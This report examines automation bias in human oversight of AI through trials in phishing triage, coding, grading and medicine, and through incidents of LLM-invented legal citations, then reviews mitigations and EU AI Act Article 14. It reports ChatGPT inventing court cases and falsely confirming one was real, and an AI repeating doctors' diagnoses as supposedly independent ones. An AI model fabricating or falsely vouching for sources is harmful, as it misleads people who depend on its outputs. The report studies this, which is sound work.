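Office workers forward suspicious emails to security analysts, who must find the few that are malicious. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested how an AI agent changes this work. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent. The 167 professional analysts in the trial each classified 25 real emails. One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had judged malicious at the front of the queue. A third received the emails in the same order but did not know that an agent had arranged them.

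The agent had classified every original email correctly, so Bono planted two errors in each queue by marking one harmless email as malicious and one malicious email as harmless.

| Email | Wrong without AI | Wrong with the agent's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and the agent was right | 18% | 12% |
| Harmless, and the agent was right | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless, but the agent marked it malicious | 48% | 54% |
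| Malicious, but the agent marked it harmless | 17% | 46% |

Only the second and fourth rows show a statistically significant difference. Analysts relied on the agent when it gave the all-clear but did not clearly change their judgments when it raised an alarm. The last row measures omission errors. Without AI, 83 percent of analysts caught the malicious email, compared with 54 percent of those who saw the wrong verdict. The wrong verdict therefore misled about 35 percent of the analysts who would otherwise have caught the email. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

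Whether this reliance was excessive depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Bono had told the analysts that the agent's "harmless" verdicts were about 95 percent correct, which was true of their queues. For every 20 such verdicts, following the agent more closely led them to judge about four more of the 19 harmless emails correctly but miss 0.29 more threats, or one extra missed threat for every 14 false alarms avoided. Analysts in the trial earned four points for catching a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so by that scoring they did well to trust the agent. A company might consider one missed attack far worse than 14 false alarms.

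Bono concludes that analysts should review only the emails that the agent marks as malicious, because they mostly agree with its other verdicts. If the agent caught 80 of every 100 malicious emails, the trial's rates suggest that analysts would confirm about 70 of those 80 and would not see the 20 it missed. If they also reviewed the emails marked harmless, they would find about 11 of the 20, for a total of 81. Analysts without AI caught 79 of every 100. Bono did not find the drop from 79 to 70 statistically significant, and the shorter queue let analysts find malicious emails several times faster. Still, a second look at the emails marked harmless is valuable when one attack can do serious damage.

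### Code and permission requests

A programmer can accept bad code in the same way, and is less likely to notice, because code with a security flaw often runs normally. In an experiment that Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford University released in 2022, 47 people worked on security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without, yet were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The assistant was far weaker than current ones, so the experiment is better evidence of misplaced confidence than of how much insecure code programmers accept now. Zhou and colleagues' later observations of 14 developers did not measure security.

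Anthropic reports that people using Claude Code decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. A user may therefore approve a plan or a command without reading the resulting code. Anthropic also found that people with expertise in the program's subject succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors, whereas coding skill made less difference. That fits the idea that a reviewer needs some independent knowledge of what the result should look like.

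Cosmic, a software company, summarises Anthropic figures in which 73 percent of agents' tool calls (their uses of other software) appeared to have a human in the loop and 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. These figures are easy to misread as a measure of how closely people supervise agents, but they do not include how often the person looked at the proposed action or rejected it.

Even an approval rate would be a poor measure of automation bias. Suppose an agent asks permission for 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful. A user who approves everything without reading would have an approval rate of 100 percent, and a perfect reviewer 99 percent. To tell the two apart, a company would have to know which actions were harmful, or plant harmless test requests that a careful user should refuse, and then count how many of these the user approved.

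### Invented sources in court filings and reports

Lawyers who use LLMs for research have submitted court filings that cite cases that do not exist. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury from a serving cart. Several people had a chance to stop the error.

An airline sued by a passenger asked the court to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late. Steven Schwartz, one of the passenger's lawyers, asked ChatGPT for earlier decisions that would help the passenger's case, and it invented some. Schwartz put them in a brief, which a colleague signed without checking the cases. The airline's lawyers replied that they could not find several of them, and the judge ordered the passenger's lawyers to provide copies. They submitted texts that ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and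 their firm $5,000.

Schwartz testified that he looked for one case elsewhere and, when he could not find it, supposed that it might be unpublished or under appeal. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it answered that it was. His initial mistake fits automation bias. The later ones look more like confirmation bias, since he explained away evidence that the case did not exist and sought reassurance from the source he was trying to check.

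A similar failure affected a government report in 2025. Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises jobseekers who fail to meet their obligations. After the report was published, a researcher at the University of Sydney noticed references to works that did not exist, including a book attributed to a colleague. Deloitte refunded part of its fee and issued a corrected report, which disclosed the use of an LLM. The department said that the recommendations had not changed. They may have rested on other evidence, but officials had evidently accepted the report without checking some of its sources.

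Lists of such incidents, including a public database of court decisions kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, show that the problem did not end with *Mata*. Like other records of AI incidents, they give no rate, because the number of known cases is the product of several unknown ones:

known cases = filings prepared with AI × share with invented sources × share of those that someone detects and reports

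Suppose a list contains 500 filings that cite cases invented by AI. If lawyers used AI for 100,000 filings and every filing with an invented case was found, the rate would be 0.5 percent. If they used it for a million, the rate would be 0.05 percent if every such filing was found, and 1 percent if only one in 20 was. The list could also grow because lawyers used AI more, even if they became more careful, or because judges started to check every citation. A court could estimate the rate directly by checking every case cited in a random sample of filings.

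Even a good estimate would cover only invented cases. A real case that does not support the lawyer's argument is harder to detect than an invented one, because someone has to read it.

### Teachers who correct a grade

The best way to test whether people defer to advice because it comes from AI is to show them the same advice under two labels. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors*, did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI system. A checklist marked each of the five answers as right or wrong, so the correct grade was easy to work out. The correct grade was 8 for half the teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for the rest, which made it too lenient. The teachers then entered their own grade.

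| Suggested grade | Average distance from the correct grade, colleague's label | Average distance, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| Too lenient | 1.94 points | 1.82 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh grade less when they thought an AI had given it, but this belief made no significant difference to how they corrected the lenient grade. The headline of Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* is therefore too broad. The result is evidence against both uniform deference and uniform aversion to machines.

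Goulas and colleagues report a 22 percent effect for harsh grades, based on a difference of 0.30 points after adjusting for county, subject and teachers' characteristics. The raw difference in the table is 0.20 points, or 14 percent. Random assignment should already have made the groups similar, so such a large change after adjustment is a reason to treat the exact size of the effect with caution. The label mattered less than the suggested grade. A teacher who left the grade at 5 would have been three points off, and on average teachers removed only about half of that error when the grade was harsh and less when it was lenient, regardless of who had supposedly suggested it.

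The explanation is less certain than the effect. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing a strict AI as competent. But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human grader in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers gave those ratings after entering their grades, so some may have been justifying their grading. The effect was clearest among younger teachers, those with higher degrees and those comfortable with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain.

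Other experiments also find that people rely on AI too much in some ways and too little in others. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated their own information, but also made less effort when the AI was confident. In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's research on selective adherence, a recent scandal may have made Dutch officials more alert to one kind of error.

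Agreement with AI in ordinary work is harder to interpret. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* reports that teaching assistants accepted 88 percent of an AI tool's judgments on student essays and corrected 12 percent. The corrections support the university's case for human oversight, but measuring how many errors the assistants missed would require a second opinion on the accepted 88 percent. The tool still seems to have helped, since students who received feedback prepared with it revised their essays better than those who received feedback from people alone.

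### Checking, feedback and who pays for an error

The fields differ in how hard it is to check an output, how soon people notice an error and whom it harms. The entries below are broad judgments about typical work.

| Field | Cost of checking | When an error comes to light | Who mainly bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | High: someone must repeat the analysis with other choices | Often never | The people affected by the policy |
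| Email security | Minutes for each email | Hours to months, if an attack succeeds | The employer and its customers |
| Software | Low where a test exists, high for hidden flaws | Seconds for a crash, perhaps years for a security flaw | The program's users |
| Law | Minutes to find a citation, longer to read the case | Weeks, if the other side checks | The client and the lawyer |
| Hiring | High: one choice reveals nothing | Only when someone compares many choices | The rejected applicant |
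| Grading | Low with a checklist, higher for essays | Days, if the student complains | The student |

Lawyers have cited nonexistent cases, and the Greek teachers missed the correct grade, even though both could have checked the output easily, the teachers by counting. They lacked a reason to doubt that particular output, so the effort of checking does not fully explain their errors.

Feedback can supply that reason, but it is often one-sided. A student may complain about a grade that is too low but rarely about one that is too high. A security analyst soon learns that an alarm was false, while a missed attack may stay hidden for months. People who adjust their trust based on the errors they hear about will then trust the system too much in cases where its errors tend to go unreported or unnoticed.

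Lawyers are unusual in this group because they can lose money and reputation over the error, and because an opponent is paid to look for it. For these reasons, the invented cases in *Mata* came to light within weeks. A job applicant ranked lower because of a biased recommendation usually cannot see the ranking, and has no opponent's brief that might reveal the error.

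## What reduces these biases

A measure against over-reliance can make people more reluctant to accept any advice, or it can help them recognise which advice is wrong. The first approach also makes people reject more good advice, so only the second reduces over-reliance without increasing under-reliance.

The caseworker from the imaginary city, who is right in 80 percent of cases when working alone, accepts 60 percent of the advice that would correct a mistake and 30 percent of the advice that would introduce one. If a warning about AI errors made the caseworker more reluctant to accept advice but did not improve discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, acceptance might fall to 48 percent for right advice and 20 percent for wrong advice. A tool that improved discrimination might cut acceptance of wrong advice to 20 percent and leave acceptance of right advice at 60 percent.

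| | Accuracy if the LLM errs in 10% of cases | Accuracy if the LLM errs in 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| No measure | 88.4% | 74.0% |
| Warning that increases reluctance | 87.0% | 76.8% |
| Tool that improves discrimination | 89.2% | 78.0% |

The warning helps when the LLM is poor but does harm when it is good. If a trial measured only how often people followed wrong advice, the warning and the tool would appear equally effective.

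Most of the measures researchers have tested apply during use and mainly target anchoring and automation bias. Changes to how developers use ratings apply during training. None of the measures below would recover the unfavourable evaluations that a search tool failed to find.

### Answering first

Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's should reduce anchoring, because the person does not start from the AI's answer. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 given special instructions. For each written case, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and 43 gave their own first. The system then listed where doctor and AI agreed and disagreed, and commented on each diagnosis.

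Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent overall, and those who answered first scored 82 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16). Anchoring on the AI was mostly a good idea in this study, because the AI alone scored close to 90 percent and the researchers planted no errors. The result is therefore not an argument against answering first in general.

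Having doctors answer first also anchored the AI, which tended to repeat the answers they entered. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases and compared the doctor's initial diagnoses with the AI's supposedly independent list. The list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 percent of the cases in which the doctor had gone first, and in 3 percent of the others. A doctor who took this agreement as confirmation would have been relying partly on their own answer repeated back to them. Developers could avoid the problem by having the AI analyse the case without the doctor's answer and showing the result afterwards.

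Doctors who answered first took slightly longer, about a minute per case, and the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded people who had not followed the instructions.

### Questions that make users think

Having users answer before they see the AI's answer is one form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept an output. Other forms delay the AI's answer or make users question it. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with explanations alone, but that people disliked the most effective designs (as recounted in Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026).

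Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on AI-assisted writing, with 214 people and five tasks, such as analysing product reviews. In each task, the AI presented a plan and then a draft based on it. They planted an error in three of the plans and carried it over into the drafts. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify what the AI had assumed at some step of the plan. Another had to consider what would happen if a key step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

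According to the paper's abstract, the assumptions exercise reduced over-reliance most effectively. People who did it accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who did the "what if" exercise, but neither group differed significantly from people who did no exercise. The evidence that the assumptions exercise works better than the "what if" exercise is therefore stronger than the evidence that either one helps.

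A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, gives the assumptions group lower odds of accurate feedback than the group with no exercise. The paper describes this as consistent with the raw results, but in those results the assumptions group was the most accurate. The effects of the tasks are also reversed. The researchers may have swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate feedback, in which case the analysis would favour the assumptions exercise over no exercise.

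Selection may also have affected the result. The researchers assigned people to the groups in rotation, but 60 people finished in the group with no exercise and only 45 in the assumptions group. About 15 more people must have dropped out of the assumptions group, and if they were the less patient ones, those who stayed would have been more careful to begin with.

The exercises did not measurably increase the tasks' overall mental load. Participants rated the combination of both exercises most helpful, but it did not significantly reduce over-reliance, so users' opinions may be a poor guide to which exercise works.

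### Warnings and traffic lights

A general warning contains no information about the case at hand, so it is more likely to change how readily people accept advice than how well they tell right advice from wrong, and it may not change either. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction did not help in Skitka's flight simulator, and doctors in Qazi's first trial were still vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of AI training.

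Qazi's team tested a more specific cue in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average from three LLMs of different families.

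The doctors who received these nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging because the participants were professionals and the cue differed from case to case. But the 7.6 points is an average across cases with sound advice and cases with wrong advice. It could reflect a gain of about 15 points on the cases with wrong advice and no change on the rest, or a gain of 20 points on the cases with wrong advice and a loss of 5 on the rest. In the second scenario, the nudges would reduce over-reliance but also lead doctors to reject more good advice.

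The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look better than it would in a clinic. Other LLMs may easily spot a planted error because ChatGPT did not write it. They are more likely to share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself, and the light would then be green when the doctor most needed a warning. The traffic light requires only a few more LLM outputs, but it is itself automated advice that doctors may follow without checking.

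### Explanations and richer displays

Explanations are supposed to let people judge the AI's reasoning for themselves. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with 240 people who judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car once from its photographs, once from its specifications and once from both. All participants saw the verdict based on both, which was right for 75 percent of the cars. Some also saw the other two verdicts, a written explanation, or all of these.

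| Display | Correct decisions | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
| With separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
| With an explanation | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
| With separate verdicts and explanations | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

The share of correct decisions, which Mishra and colleagues call "appropriate reliance", rose by about five points from the simplest display to the fullest. But how often people overrode wrong advice did not differ significantly across the four displays. In a pooled comparison, participants who saw the separate verdicts overrode wrong advice significantly less often than those who did not (36 percent compared with 42).

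By the signal detection formulas, discrimination rose only from about 0.31 with the simplest display to 0.38 with the fullest, while reluctance fell from about −0.31 to −0.56. People mainly became more willing to agree with the AI, which improved their decisions because it was right three times in four. Anyone who had accepted every verdict would have scored 75 percent, higher than any of the groups. Had the AI been right half the time, the same habits would have produced 55.8 percent correct decisions with the simplest display and 56.4 percent with the fullest.

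The separate verdicts were meant to expose conflicts within the AI's assessment. Participants followed the advice more when the two verdicts agreed, but did not change their behaviour when the verdicts conflicted. Agreement did not indicate accuracy in this experiment, because the researchers had chosen cars for which the AI was equally accurate either way. With an ordinary system, agreement between different kinds of evidence would usually be a sign of accuracy, so it was reasonable for participants to trust it. Ignoring disagreement could be a more serious mistake with such a system than it was in the experiment.

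Berger and colleagues found no clear overall improvement in discrimination across 16 experimental conditions in which an AI explained its advice. An explanation may still help if it makes an answer quick to check, for instance by citing the page of an evaluation that contains the figure. But it also gives the analyst more to read, and if it persuades without informing, the analyst will accept more errors.

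### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

A system can also abstain when it is unsure, which leaves the user with less wrong advice to detect. Suppose the caseworker's LLM would err in 100 of 1,000 cases, and it withholds its advice in 100 cases that include 50 of those errors. The caseworker's accuracy rises from 88.4 to 89.0 percent. If the LLM withheld advice in 100 cases at random, accuracy would fall to 87.6 percent, because the caseworker would mostly lose good advice. The benefit of abstention therefore depends on how well the LLM recognises its own likely errors.

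The effect of AI abstention also depends on how people treat the advice the AI still gives. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI that advised on every personal finance decision with one that advised on only some. Abstention made people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance more willing to accept the advice they did receive, and tended to make other people less willing. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the increased acceptance to relief from repeatedly weighing the AI's view against one's own.

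The AI in this experiment abstained at random and always gave sound advice, so greater acceptance meant less under-reliance. The experiment did not test whether people catch errors. If an AI appears to give advice only when it is confident but still makes some mistakes, users who are more open to its advice could accept more of those mistakes. Abstention also deprives less knowledgeable users of help on decisions they find difficult.

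### Rewards for accuracy

Paying people for correct answers gives them a reason to check. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, rewards and feedback made participants much less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, but no less likely to follow its right ones. Their discrimination, or ability to tell right advice from wrong, was about 1.2 by the signal detection formula, compared with 0.3 without rewards and feedback. No other experiment described here shows as clear an improvement in discrimination.

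The feedback may explain much of the effect, however, and the puzzles were unusually easy to check. Payment had less effect in the experiments on film details, where many people had no relevant knowledge. The bonus for checking emissions figures had no clear effect, perhaps because only the most accurate tenth of participants could earn it. Rewards probably work best where people can find the right answer with a little effort. To reward accuracy, an employer would also have to know the right answers to some cases.

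### Combining independent judgments

An organisation can keep people from seeing an AI's advice before they decide, instead of teaching them to handle it better. Berger and colleagues propose a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person, who has not seen the AI's advice either, breaks the tie. Neither person can anchor on the AI's answer or accept it unchecked.

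For yes-or-no decisions with independent errors and two equally accurate people, the accuracy is:

accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

Here h is each person's accuracy and a is the AI's accuracy. The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, only the person is right, and only the AI is right. In the last two cases, the tiebreaker must also be right.

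Suppose the city uses this procedure for 1,000 applications, with caseworkers who are right 80 percent of the time and an LLM that is right 90 percent of the time. The first caseworker and the LLM are both right in 720 cases. They disagree in 260, and the second caseworker settles 208 of those correctly. The total is 928 correct decisions, compared with 884 when the caseworker received the LLM's advice and 900 for the LLM alone.

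The result is less impressive if the same difficult files mislead everyone. Suppose each caseworker is still right 80 percent of the time overall, but also misjudges 60 of the 100 files the LLM gets wrong, and the caseworkers' errors are otherwise independent of each other.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with LLM advice | 88.4% | 87.2% |
| Accuracy with independent combination | 92.8% | 89.4% |
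| Correct decisions among the LLM's 100 errors, with advice | 56 | 28 |
| Correct decisions among the LLM's 100 errors, with combination | 64 | 16 |

When caseworkers and the LLM make the same errors, combining their independent judgments still beats giving caseworkers the LLM's advice overall, but it no longer beats the LLM alone. In 60 cases, the first caseworker and the LLM agree on the wrong answer, so nobody checks the case again. In the other 40, the first caseworker is right, but the second usually agrees with the LLM.

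Berger and colleagues' data show the same weakness. They applied the procedure to decisions that people in earlier experiments had made without advice, rather than testing it in a live trial. Across ten datasets, it was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice. It did about 10 points better than advice when the AI was right and about 12 points worse when the AI was wrong, and it was more accurate overall because the AI was usually right. Tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answers in only 47 percent of disagreements, whereas people who received wrong advice that contradicted their own view rejected it 80 percent of the time.

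The main drawback is that the procedure needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. Some of the gain presumably comes from that extra opinion. A stricter test would also bring in a second person when someone given AI advice disagrees with it. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving the most skilled people for breaking ties, which would limit the expense. The procedure can fail when the tiebreakers are poor. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people did little better than chance, it did worse than three of the forms of explained AI advice.

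The procedure also requires a fixed set of options, so it suits deciding whether an applicant qualifies but not writing a report. An analyst could still use it for parts of a report, such as having a colleague and the LLM separately judge whether each evaluation is sound.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias. Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the supplier must enable overseers "to remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The supplier must also enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

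A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule resembles combining independent judgements, but it allows both people to see the system's answer before forming their own, so both may anchor on it.

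These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as education and asylum. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The amendment also weakened a separate duty on AI literacy, so that suppliers and users, who previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, now have to take measures to support the development of that knowledge.

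Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that suppliers may treat the awareness requirement as a duty to post a notice. They also point out that the requirement falls on the supplier, while the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system. That organisation controls the workload, the training and the consequences of mistakes. The Act requires it to assign oversight to competent people, but places no specific duty on it concerning automation bias. Enforcement would also be difficult, because many decisions have no known right answer against which an authority could prove bias.

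Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that awareness of automation bias will do much on its own, and the evidence on training and warnings supports this doubt. A supplier could also go too far and encourage overseers to distrust good outputs, which would harm people whose applications they wrongly reject. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law should be read as requiring effective measures, and that technical standards should refer to current research on the bias. Such a standard could require tests with cases whose right answers are known, and limit both the share of wrong outputs that overseers accept and the share of right outputs that they reject.
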